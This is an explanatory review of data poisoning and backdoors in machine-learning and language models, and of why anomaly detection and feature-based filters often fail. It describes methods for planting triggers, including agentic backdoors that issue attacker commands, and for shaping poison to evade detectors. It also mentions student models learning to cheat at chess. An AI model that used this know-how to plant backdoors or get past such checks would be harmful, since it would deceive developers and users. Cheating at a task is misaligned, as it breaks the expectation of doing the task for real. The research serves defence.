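# Limits of anomaly detection, adversarial training and differential privacy as defences against data poisoning

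## How data poisoning works and what a local defence protects

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that a model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. The victim trains the model, often months later and without any contact with the attacker. Research on data poisoning goes back to the 2000s, when it mostly concerned spam filters and other security software. Developers now train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on text from the public web, where anyone can publish, so these models can be poisoned too.

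Much of the work on protection against data poisoning concerns three techniques. Anomaly detection removes training examples that look unusual, adversarial training exposes the model to inputs altered to cause errors, and differential privacy limits the influence of any single example. Each protects a particular dataset or training run. They are not designed to establish who poisoned a shared data source, which other developers trained on it, or who is accountable for the poisoning.

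### From training data to planted behaviour

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model has billions of them. Training starts from more or less random values. The training program takes a small batch of examples and computes a loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the desired output. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss, adjusts the parameters slightly, and moves to the next batch. Language models go through at least two rounds of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset then turns it into a usable assistant. The training procedure does not check where an example came from or why someone wrote it.

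*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks into three categories. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy. Someone who swaps the labels "spam" and "not spam" on several thousand messages makes the resulting filter worse for everyone who uses it, which is why this is also called an availability attack. Targeted poisoning changes the output on a few chosen inputs. A fraudster who wants one invoice to reach its victim might plant messages that resemble it, all marked harmless, and the filter would still sort other mail correctly.

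The remaining category is the backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is in the input. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) built a small one into a classifier of handwritten digits. They added a white patch to the corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". They mixed these with correctly labelled images, including 9,000 unpatched images of the same digits. The trained classifier labelled 60.5% of patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7, though no training image of those digits had a patch. It almost never made this mistake on unpatched images, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

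The real incidents that Cinà and colleagues list are cruder. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from conversations with its users, and in 2016 it picked up offensive statements from them. A group of extremists uploaded mislabelled photographs of portable ovens to plant an antisemitic result in Google's image search.

A reviewer who looked at the digits one by one would notice a 3 labelled "7". In a clean-label poison, the label looks correct to a human reader, and the attacker manipulates the content instead. For example, an attacker can make faint pixel changes to a photograph of a dog labelled "dog" so that its internal representation in the model is close to that of another photograph, which the attacker wants the model to misread.

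The poisoning budget, k, is the number of training examples the attacker controls, though many papers give it as a share of the dataset. Most backdoor studies keep that share at 5% or lower. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to the assumption that the attacker is an outsider, who can poison only a little of the data without the developer noticing. A malicious developer could poison all of it.

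The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, this rate is of little use without a measure of the model's behaviour on inputs that lack the trigger, since a model that misbehaves all the time is easy to catch. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to pass. Testing a defence only on older attacks shows how well it works against attackers who do not know about it. Cinà and colleagues recommend evaluating defences against the worst case, an attacker with complete knowledge of the system.

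### What each defence changes

Anomaly detection, or data sanitization, changes the dataset before training. The defender scores every example by how unusual it looks, deletes the highest scorers and trains on the rest. The score may be the example's distance from the average of its class, how improbable its wording is, or how unusual an existing model's internal activity is when processing it. The method assumes that poison differs from honest data in whatever the score measures. It also assumes that most of the data is honest, because the filter learns what is usual from the same dataset the attacker has tampered with. Filtering also deletes rare but honest examples, which limits how aggressively anyone can filter.

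Adversarial training leaves the training data as it is and alters the inputs during training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss L(f(x), y) over examples x with labels y. Adversarial training minimises the average worst-case loss, max L(f(x + δ), y), over all alterations δ smaller than a chosen limit. In practice, the program searches for a small change that makes the model err, then trains on the changed input with the original label. Researchers developed the method to protect finished models from manipulated inputs and later applied it to poisoning. As a defence against poisoning, it relies on the poison working through changes of roughly the size and kind that the search covers, and on each example having the right label. For language models, the altered inputs are typically prompts that provoke bad behaviour, and the defender has to find prompts close enough to the attacker's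 trigger.

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can move the parameters. The usual method, DP-SGD, computes a separate gradient g for each example and limits its length to C by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖). It then adds random noise to the sum of these gradients before updating the model. Two numbers, ε and δ (a different δ from the alteration above), limit how far one record can shift the distribution of models that training might produce. This works without identifying the poisoned records, but the limit loosens with each additional record the attacker controls, so the defence assumes the attacker controls only a few.

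### Local defences, and four meanings of "global"

A local defence is one that a single party applies to a single dataset, training run or model. Anomaly detection, adversarial training and differential privacy are all local defences. If a laboratory downloads a crawl of the web and filters out every poisoned page, its own model is safe. But the pages are still online, and the next laboratory to download the crawl gets them too. The filtering also doesn't identify who poisoned them.

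The word "global" causes more confusion than "local", because writers on poisoning use it for at least four things. It can refer to the whole supply chain, meaning the people who publish text, the organisations that crawl it, the curators of datasets, the developers who pretrain models, and the firms that fine-tune and sell them. It can also refer to countries. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, urges governments to count public datasets and model repositories as part of the national-security attack surface. These two meanings differ, since a supply chain may lie entirely within one country, and an agreement among all governments could still leave out the volunteer who maintains a popular dataset.

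In federated learning, "global" is a technical term. Hospitals or phones train on their own data and send only parameter updates to a server, which combines them into a shared "global model". A server that screens incoming updates for poison protects the global model, but it is still a local defence in the sense given above, because it is one party guarding one training run. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, call for a "global framework" that covers all attacks on data and models together, since one attack can prepare another. Poisoning, for instance, can make it easier to find out whose records a model trained on. Accountability is an identified party's duty to explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The relevant unit for accountability is the supply chain, and countries matter because the parties along that chain answer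 to different laws.

### How much poison an attack needs

Until recently, studies of pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens. On this assumption, large models are harder to poison because the amount of text the attacker must supply grows with the corpus.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption and found it wrong for the backdoor they planted. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, and trained additional models of the two smallest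 sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and produce gibberish afterwards.

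The researchers measured success by how much perplexity, a gauge of how improbable a text is, rose when they appended the trigger to a prompt. Text was visibly nonsensical at a rise of 50. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

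Souly and colleagues also found this pattern when they resumed the pretraining of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model with poison that made it switch from English to German. At poison shares between 0.1% and 5%, the attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. However, poison packed densely into a few batches was less effective per example, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the association. Continued training on clean text also gradually weakened the German backdoor.

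*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a theory of why so little poison suffices. In a linear model, the trigger acts only by shifting the average of the poisoned examples. If the attacker controls a fraction π of the data, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate scales as π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times stronger. A network that learns its own features can build a dedicated detector for the trigger. The required strength then scales as π^(−1/4), and the same cut in poison requires a trigger only about three times stronger. Accuracy on clean inputs barely changes in either case. The proof covers a single artificial neuron and the experiments use small image collections, so the language-model result is less surprising in light of the theory but does not follow from it.

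Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy, and Anthropic described the result as one about simple backdoors and low-stakes behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic fine-tuning after pretraining. Their largest model was also far smaller than the leading commercial ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) stresses this limit when it warns against assuming that 250 poisoned documents are enough to teach complex behaviour. The 2026 tests tried behaviours that are harder to teach, but on models smaller than 13 billion parameters.

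The most direct of them, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), supports the warning. Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned only the pretraining text of models with up to 4 billion parameters. They then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that operate a computer, and tested whether a trigger made the agents issue an attacker's command. With 250 poisoned documents, the agents never issued it. With 2,500, the largest model issued it on 1.4% of prompts, given 32 tries at each, in a single training run. Poisoning 0.1% of all tokens and using a different, more effective trigger raised the figure to 92.7% of prompts over 32 tries, or 50.9% of individual tries. It is unclear whether a constant number of poisoned documents is enough to produce this behaviour, because single runs with 50,000 documents gave erratic results of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in models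 of increasing size. The evidence for a constant number is firmer in fine-tuning. Across 161 runs with a tool-using agent, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, though no attack worked with fewer than 750.

Adding clean data can help the attacker. Clarke and colleagues took 5,000 lists of numbers written by a model told to answer only in German, each in reply to a prompt containing the name Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German, even after as many training steps as the researchers used for their largest mixture of poisoned and clean lists. When they added 100,000 clean lists from prompts without that name, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. The researchers'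 explanation is that the task and the name always occur together in the poisoned lists, so nothing in those lists ties the German to the name, whereas clean examples of the same task supply the contrast. The digit backdoor showed the same pattern, succeeding only 9.8% of the time before the 9,000 clean images were added. An auditor who tested the suspect batch by itself would therefore have passed it, although the attacks still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples.

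In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied indiscriminate poisoning by corrupting a share p of the pretraining text and comparing each model with an otherwise identical one trained on uncorrupted text. The relative loss of quality on clean text was roughly proportional to p^a, where the exponent a was not a whole number and drifted with model size and training time. Under this relationship, halving the share divides the damage by 2^a. To do the same general damage to a model trained on a larger corpus, an attacker would thus have to increase the amount of poisoned text in proportion, which a simple backdoor apparently does not require.

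An attacker still has to get the poison into the training corpus. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites a cost of about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned pictures. For text, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, used simulation, without touching live sites, to estimate how often comments posted under web pages would reach a corpus. They found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters of an open training pipeline. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so landing 250 comments would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which the researchers consider feasible with automation. Comparing these comments with the 250 documents of Souly and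 colleagues favours the attacker, because the comments averaged under 40 words and the documents averaged 1,680 tokens.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one brand over a competitor. When this text made up 0.1% of training tokens, a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the promoted brand in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Clean instruction tuning reduced the gap to under three percentage points. The quality filters removed most pages with comments, but they score whole documents and did not distinguish planted comments from natural ones. They let through 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with natural ones, a difference the researchers did not consider significant.

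## Anomaly detection: why coordinated poison passes the filter

Anomaly detection compares each training example with the rest of the dataset, whereas a quality filter scores a page by how well written it seems. The reasoning is that poison resembling honest data would hardly change the model, so an attacker has to make it unusual. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five common detectors against attackers who know about them, and found that poisoned points can each look ordinary and still do great damage together.

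The defender first fits a detector to the whole dataset, including the poison. For a simple detector, this only means computing the average of each class. In these experiments, the defender then deleted the highest-scoring 5% of each class before training, and the attacker could add poison equal to at most 3% of the clean data. If the detector had scored every poisoned point above every clean one, this deletion would have removed all or nearly all of the poison.

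### Five scores, and local outliers

Koh and colleagues studied classifiers with two classes. In the table, x is a training point with label y, μ₊ and μ₋ are the centroids (averages) of the two classes, and μ_y is the centroid of class y.

| Detector | Anomaly score | How poison can score low |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to centroid | ‖x − μ_y‖ | Stay within the permitted radius |
| Slab | Absolute value of (μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y), which measures distance only along the line joining the two averages | Stay within the permitted band |
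| Training loss | Loss on x of a model trained on the unfiltered data | Pull that model far enough for it to fit the poison |
| SVD residual | Length of the part of x outside the main directions in which the data varies | Cluster, so that the main directions include the poison |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour, with k = 5 | Cluster |

SVD stands for singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the directions that account for most of the variation in a dataset.

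Even without an attacker, a single threshold on the nearest-neighbour score deletes ordinary points from sparse regions, because honest data is usually denser in some regions than in others. Local outlier scores correct for this by comparing the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. ("Local" refers to a neighbourhood in the data, not to local defences.) Suppose a point's fifth-nearest neighbour is 1 unit away, while each of its five nearest neighbours has its own fifth-nearest neighbour 0.2 units away. The ratio of these distances is 5, so the point stands out. In a sparse region where all these distances are about 2, the ratio is about 1, so the point looks normal even though its neighbours are farther away.

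### Clustered poison and poison within the threshold

Neighbour-based scores fail when the attacker places poisoned points so that they are each other's nearest neighbours. With k = 5, a lone poisoned point far from the honest data has a large fifth-neighbour distance, and the filter deletes it. If the attacker places six poisoned points at the same spot, each has five others at distance zero, so all six get the lowest possible score, zero, however far they are from the honest data. (Five are enough if the software counts a point as its own nearest neighbour.) The Enron email dataset used in the study has 4,137 training messages, so a 3% poisoning budget allows 124 points, enough for 20 such groups.

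A local score does not solve the problem. If the six points are 0.01 apart instead of identical, each point and its neighbours have a fifth-neighbour distance of about 0.01, so the ratio is about 1. Koh and colleagues did not test local scores, but the same arithmetic applies to any score that relies only on a point's nearest neighbours. Deleting exact duplicates doesn't help much, because the attacker can add slight random noise to each copy.

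Clustering the poison points also lowers their SVD and training-loss scores. If the cluster has enough points, its direction becomes one of the main directions of the data, which shrinks the points' residuals. The model is also more likely to fit the poison, because fitting one point in the cluster fits them all.

Koh and colleagues proved that having to cluster the poison does not weaken the attack on two common linear classifiers, support vector machines and logistic regression. The proof assumes that the filter accepts a fixed convex region for each class, meaning a region without dents or holes. Under that assumption, any model the attacker can produce with n scattered poisoned points can also be produced with at most n points at just two locations, one per class. In practice the region shifts when the poison moves, but it tends to do so in the attacker's favour.

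The centroid and slab detectors are less sensitive to clusters, because 3% of the data can hardly move a class average. Against these, the attacker looks for the most damaging points that stay within the threshold. In data with many features, the threshold leaves a wide choice of points. Suppose honest points have 10,000 features, each varying independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Nearly all honest points then lie about √10,000 = 100 from the average. The attacker can put all the poison at one spot 100 away, no farther out than an ordinary honest point. Poison equal to 3% of the clean data moves the average by about 2.9 in that direction. That is small compared with the radius of 100, so the filter barely changes, but it is nearly three standard deviations along that one direction. Even a perfect model of honest data would not flag any single poisoned point. Koh and colleagues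 mention distributions of this kind as a reason to doubt that better outlier detectors will solve the problem.

Finding the most damaging points is hard, because they affect the test error only through the model that the defender later trains. The fastest of the three attacks in the paper works backwards from a model the attacker would like the defender to end up with. This decoy model, with parameters θ*, has a high test error but fits the clean training data fairly well. Training settles where the gradients of all the examples cancel out, so the attacker looks for poison that satisfies

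Σ_clean ∇ℓ(θ*; x, y) + Σ_poison ∇ℓ(θ*; x, y) = 0,

plus a small term for any penalty on large parameters. The first sum is known once the attacker has chosen θ*, so only the poisoned points remain to be found. The attacker can also require them to have a low loss under θ*, which gets them past the training-loss filter if the attack works. This attack took 27 seconds to raise the error on the Enron emails to 17%. A version that repeatedly adjusts the poison by following the gradient of the test error took 286 minutes.

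### Results on text and images

With 3% poison, the strongest attack raised the error of a spam classifier trained on the Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and that of an IMDB film review classifier from 12% to 29%. Koh and colleagues ran each of the five filters separately and judged each attack by its result against the filter that limited it most.

Older attacks did much worse because their designers had not planned for filters. None of those that Koh and colleagues tried got past all five filters. One gradient-based attack could not push the Enron error above 10%, even after they modified it to respect the centroid and slab thresholds. The training-loss filter kept the error from another attack to 10% as well. Filtering is therefore useful against an attacker who does not expect it.

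The results also varied by dataset. The gradient-following attack had almost no effect on images of the digits 1 and 7, but it raised the error from 1% to 8% on photographs of dogs and fish. In 2017 the same three researchers had proved that the centroid and slab filters together limit the damage on these two image collections when the share of poison is small, but they could not prove this for the emails or the film reviews. They suspect that text is easier to attack because it has more features and its classes are harder to separate, but leave the question open.

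These classifiers were all linear, and the attacks rely on finding the best possible parameters, which is not feasible for a neural network. The attacker also knew the clean training data, the test set and the defender's training procedure. When the defender used a different loss function or made only one pass over the data, the attacks still got past four of the filters, but the training-loss filter reduced the damage considerably. The poisoned emails were lists of word counts that might not correspond to any grammatical sentence, so a human reader might have noticed them.

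In the Enron experiments, a stronger penalty on large parameters generally made the attacks more damaging when the defender used the centroid filter, even though such a penalty reduces the effect of any single point. The model became less able to fit the poison and the honest emails at the same time, and its accuracy on honest emails fell.

### Filters for deep networks

A defender can score an image by its features, the numbers a deep network computes internally, instead of by its pixels. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of filter against a targeted, clean-label attack. The attacker picks one photograph and a wrong label for it, then makes faint changes to training images that correctly carry that label. The changes align the average gradient of these images with the gradient the chosen photograph would produce with the wrong label. A network trained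 on the altered images therefore learns to give the photograph the wrong label, even though the photograph was not in the training set.

The filtering test used CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with 4% poison. The totals imply that all 2,000 poisoned images were in a single class of 5,000 and that the filter worked on that class alone. Removing the 10% with the highest outlier scores deleted 248 poisoned and 252 clean images on average over six runs, whereas random deletion would have removed 200 and 300. Removing 20% deleted 467 poisoned images, compared with 400 for random deletion. The 10% filter left 1,752 poisoned images, and in other experiments with the same size of pixel change, 500 were enough for the attack to succeed about 90% of the time. However, poison made up an unusually high 40% of the filtered class, which makes it difficult for any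 detector to learn what is normal.

Two better-known filters look for structure that poisoned images share. Tran and colleagues introduced spectral signatures in 2018. As *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes the procedure, the defender trains a model on the full dataset, suspect examples included, and collects the features h of all the examples with a given label. The defender then subtracts their average h̄, finds the direction v in which the features vary most, and scores each example by the size of (h − h̄)·v. After deleting the highest scorers, the defender retrains the model. According to *SCRUB-FL* (2026), this can expose a backdoor because, as the model learns to link the trigger to the attacker's label, the features of poisoned examples become more like one another than like those of clean examples in the class. That common component can become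 the direction of greatest variation. The SVD score in the earlier table instead measures what lies outside the main directions.

Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues proposed at about the same time, divides the features of each class into two groups. If one group is suspiciously small, the defender treats it as poison. Both methods use the clustering that defeats a nearest-neighbour filter, but they work only if the poison forms a cluster distinct from the clean examples of its class.

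The two filters can work well against poison that was not designed to evade them. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, tested them on 100 public datasets poisoned with the *Witches' Brew* attack, using 1% poison and smaller pixel changes. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 45% of cases and the networks were 95% accurate on ordinary test images. Spectral signatures cut the success rate to 10% and accuracy to 93%; activation clustering cut them to 11% and 91%.

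These results look much better than the counts of deleted images in *Witches' Brew*, perhaps partly because most of the poison does nothing. Yang and colleagues trained on different subsets of the 500 poisoned images and found that only about 8% of them, or 40 images, were responsible for the attack's success. A filter that deletes those 40 stops the attack even if the other 460 remain, so the count of deleted images is an imperfect measure of protection. The weaker attack and smaller budget probably also account for some of the difference.

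Yang and colleagues also built a filter to find the effective images. During training, the gradients of these images come to differ from those of their own class and from one another. The filter periodically picks a set of representative images from each class, assigns every other image to the representative with the most similar gradient, and deletes any representative with no images assigned to it. This reduced the attack's success rate to between 0.7% and 2.3%, depending on the settings, with accuracy between 87% and 92.5%. An attacker who knew about the filter would try to give the effective images similar gradients so that they would be grouped together and not deleted. Yang and colleagues expect that this would take a lot of resources and might weaken the attack, but they did not test it.

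### Adaptive attacks on feature-based filters

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both assume that poisoned and clean examples separate in the network's features. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, confirmed this for a wide range of existing backdoor attacks, then designed attacks that violate the assumption. They added some images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, which weakens the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. They also varied the trigger from image to image and made it fainter in training than in later use. The poisoned images then no longer form a distinct group, but the full trigger still works on the finished model. *TED-LaST* (2025) notes that such techniques work with more than one kind of poison, so an attacker can combine several in one attack.

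More recent tests on images give mixed results. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) tests a filter that compares the suspect model with CLIP, a separately trained model that matches images with text. The attackers had full knowledge of the method and poisoned 5% of the data. When the trigger's position and opacity varied at random, many poisoned images escaped, but these mostly had weak triggers, and the filter caught most of the strongly marked ones. How much this weakens the attack is unclear, since a faint trigger in training can be enough if the attacker uses a stronger one later.

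Spectral signatures failed against the clean-label backdoor in *Checkerboard* (2026), which adds a faint pattern to correctly labelled images. The filter found none of the poisoned images in CIFAR-10 or in a 100-class subset of the much larger ImageNet, and it wrongly flagged 15% and 19% of the clean images, respectively. *Checkerboard* attributes the failure to the pattern being too weak to create a distinct group of features.

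Filters can also fail when nobody is trying to evade them. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combined the two methods for use on medical images and also tested them on CIFAR-10. With 10% poison, clustering found none of it. Spectral signatures ranked a random poisoned image above a random clean one 54.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The authors link the clustering failure to a rule that flags a group only if it makes up less than a set fraction of its class, so a large enough group of poison passes. They cannot explain why spectral signatures, which use no such rule, also failed.

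The most favourable result against an adaptive attacker comes from a defence that changes training instead of deleting data. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) uses a network with separate branches and steers what it learns from poisoned and clean images into different branches. The adaptive attacker optimised the poison so that its features closely matched those of the clean images. On CIFAR-10, this attack succeeded 80.8% of the time without the defence and 1.9% with it, while accuracy on clean images rose from 75.6% to 90.0%. The paper argues that the disguise depended on the attacker's training objective and did not carry over when the defender trained the model differently. This suggests that matching features is harder for an attacker who controls only the data, although the evidence is one attack on one small network.

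An attack that gets past particular filters may still be detectable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes evading a detector from making a backdoor computationally infeasible to reconstruct. For several stealthy text attacks, it finds no computational barrier to reconstruction once the defender can make observations comparable to the attacker's. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in some simple models. That example has no other poison to cluster with, so it could be easy to filter out, but the paper leaves that question open.

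Another limit applies to any filter. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that finding backdoored examples is an ill-defined task without assumptions about the attack. Suppose many photographs of horses in a dataset carry the same photographer's watermark. A model may learn to answer "horse" whenever the watermark appears, just as it would learn a planted trigger, and the images alone don't show whether anyone intended this.

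### The 2025 claim of provable detection

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) claims to avoid this problem by proving that any effective attack is detectable. The method needs a dataset known to be clean as well as the suspect one, and a model trained on each. For a new input, it measures how well each possible label fits, compared with the examples in each dataset. The p-value of a label is the share of examples that fit at least as badly, and a label counts as plausible if its p-value is above a threshold ε. The test flags the input if no label is plausible under both datasets. For example, a photograph of a fighter jet with a trigger patch might have "fighter jet" as its only plausible label under the clean data and "airliner" under the poisoned data.

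The guarantee against false alarms assumes that the two datasets are independent and that each is exchangeable, meaning that reordering its examples would not change their joint probability. The chance of finding no shared plausible label is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)², which is 9.75% for ε = 0.05 and about 28% for ε = 0.15. In the experiments, however, the datasets were not independent, because the poisoned one was an altered copy of the clean one.

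The guarantee of detection depends heavily on the definition of an effective attack. An attack is effective on an input, at a given threshold, if the attacker's label is implausible under the clean data and is the only plausible label under the poisoned data. The two datasets then share no plausible label for that input, so detection follows almost directly from the definition, even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. But an attack can do harm without meeting the definition at a low threshold. If the poisoned model gave the attacker's label a p-value of 0.6 and the true label 0.4, it would predict the attacker's label, yet a test with ε = 0.05 could miss the attack. Raising ε to 0.5 would catch it if the clean data made the attacker's label implausible at that level, but the bound on false alarms would then be 75%.

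In practice the test did much better than these bounds. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by a visible patch and ε = 0.05, it missed 1.4% of patched test images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of clean ones. Against the *Witches' Brew* attack, which succeeded in 35 of 100 trials, it missed 9% and wrongly flagged 3% with ε = 0.15. These results contradict the view that this kind of clean-label poison is undetectable. Esfandiari and colleagues did not test an attack designed to evade their method.

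The test also differs from the filters above because it flags inputs to a finished model instead of identifying training examples to delete. The formal definition covers attacks that alter existing examples but not those that add new ones, such as posting poisoned pages for a web crawler to collect. According to the paper, the test can detect added poison too, but the paper does not define what success would mean for such an attack.

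The method is best suited to a dataset that was once clean but that someone may have altered since. The test runs in polynomial time, whereas the earlier detection guarantee by Khaddaj and colleagues requires solving a problem that is intractable in the worst case. The bigger limitation is that the test needs clean data. Esfandiari and colleagues do not know how much it needs, and Koh and colleagues point out that a defender with enough clean data could train the model on that alone.

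## Poisoned text that looks ordinary one example at a time

Anomaly detection relies on poisoned examples standing out, but an attacker can spread an influence across so many text examples that no single one contains anything suspicious.

Suppose an ordinary writer uses a certain word in 5% of answers, and a writer with a hidden preference uses it in 6%. An answer that contains the word is only 1.2 times as likely to come from the second writer as from the first, which is no reason to delete it. But in 50,000 answers, the first writer would use the word in about 2,500 and the second in about 3,000, while chance typically shifts these totals by only about 50. Training also accumulates small differences across examples. If each example's gradient has a small component in the direction of the preference and a much larger random part, the small components add up in proportion to the number of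 examples, n, while the random parts grow only in proportion to √n, so with enough examples the preference outweighs the noise.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that one language model can pass a preference to another through data unrelated to that preference, which they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's favourite more often than it had before fine-tuning. A reviewer could read every list in the training data without finding a reason to delete one.

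The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model, the pretrained model that each started from. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues point out in *Beyond Owls* (2026) that a preference for owls did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers the explanation that a preference corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activations, and that part of this direction is specific to the model. Across ten traits, pushing a model's activations in that direction improved its predictions of the teacher's text most reliably when the same model had written the text.

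Subliminal learning is also fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original parameters and training a small add-on, and not when all the parameters were trained. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt.

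Dubiński and colleagues transferred more complicated traits between copies of the same model. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student, trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with male names. In another experiment, the share of chess games in which a student tried to cheat rose from 10.9% to 58.3%. In both cases the student learned from both the text and the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens. Someone who publishes poisoned text on the web cannot supply those probabilities.

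### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to realistic training data and to students unrelated to the teacher. They simulated a laboratory fine-tuning a model on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions, to make its answers shorter. The teacher answered these instructions briefly, under a system prompt telling it to love one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They then removed every answer in which a keyword list or a language model detected a trace of the target. The remaining answers look harmless. In the pro-Catholic set, one names Leonardo da Vinci as the world's most famous painter and another gives Madrid as the capital of Spain.

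The four main students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Google's Gemma 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2. The researchers asked each one 50 versions of a question such as which president it liked best. When Gemma 3 was the teacher, the students named the target in 51% of answers on average. The rate ranged from 2% for OLMo 2 on Stalin to 92% for Gemma 3 on Reagan. Students trained on answers from a teacher without the hidden instruction named the target less than 1% of the time. When GPT-4.1 was the teacher, the average was 37%, and the pro-Stalin data had almost no effect.

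Text written by Gemma 3 led GPT-4.1 to name Reagan 84% of the time, so the attack does not need a shared base model. Draganov and colleagues suspect that different models learn similar associations between wording and subjects during pretraining. That would fit their finding that instructions with many possible answers, such as a request for a story, transferred the preference much better than instructions with few. Open praise of the target did not make the data effective. When the researchers biased a teacher by altering its activations and left the praise in, in most cases students named the target or something closely related in fewer than 20% of answers.

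### Eleven defences

Draganov and colleagues tested some defences in an "oracle" condition, where the defender knows how the attack works and what its target is. No real defender would know this much, so a failure in this condition is stronger evidence against a defence than an ordinary failure. The table gives the average success rate over the four targets, with Gemma 3 as the teacher.

| Defence | What it does | Four students | GPT-4.1 Mini |
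|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves the data unchanged | 51% | 63% |
| Random deletion | Deletes 10% of examples, as a control | 56% | 60% |
| Word frequency | Deletes examples with words that are unusually common compared with the original Alpaca data | 52% | 63% |
| Word frequency, oracle | Compares with clean, concise answers instead | 53% | 61% |
| LLM judge | A language model looks for suspicious themes in a sample, then deletes matching examples | 53% | 54% |
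| LLM judge, oracle | The judge receives a full description of the attack | 48% | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | A language model rewrites every answer | 36% | 33% |
| Activation clustering | Looks for suspicious groups of embeddings | Not tested | 50% |
| Spectral signatures | Scores embeddings along their main direction of variation | Not tested | 63% |
| SPECTRE | Uses robust statistics to find outlying embeddings | Not tested | 58% |
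| Isolation forest | Scores how easily random splits separate an embedding from the rest | Not tested | 57% |
| Trained classifier, oracle | Learns from examples of the actual poison | Not tested | 32% |

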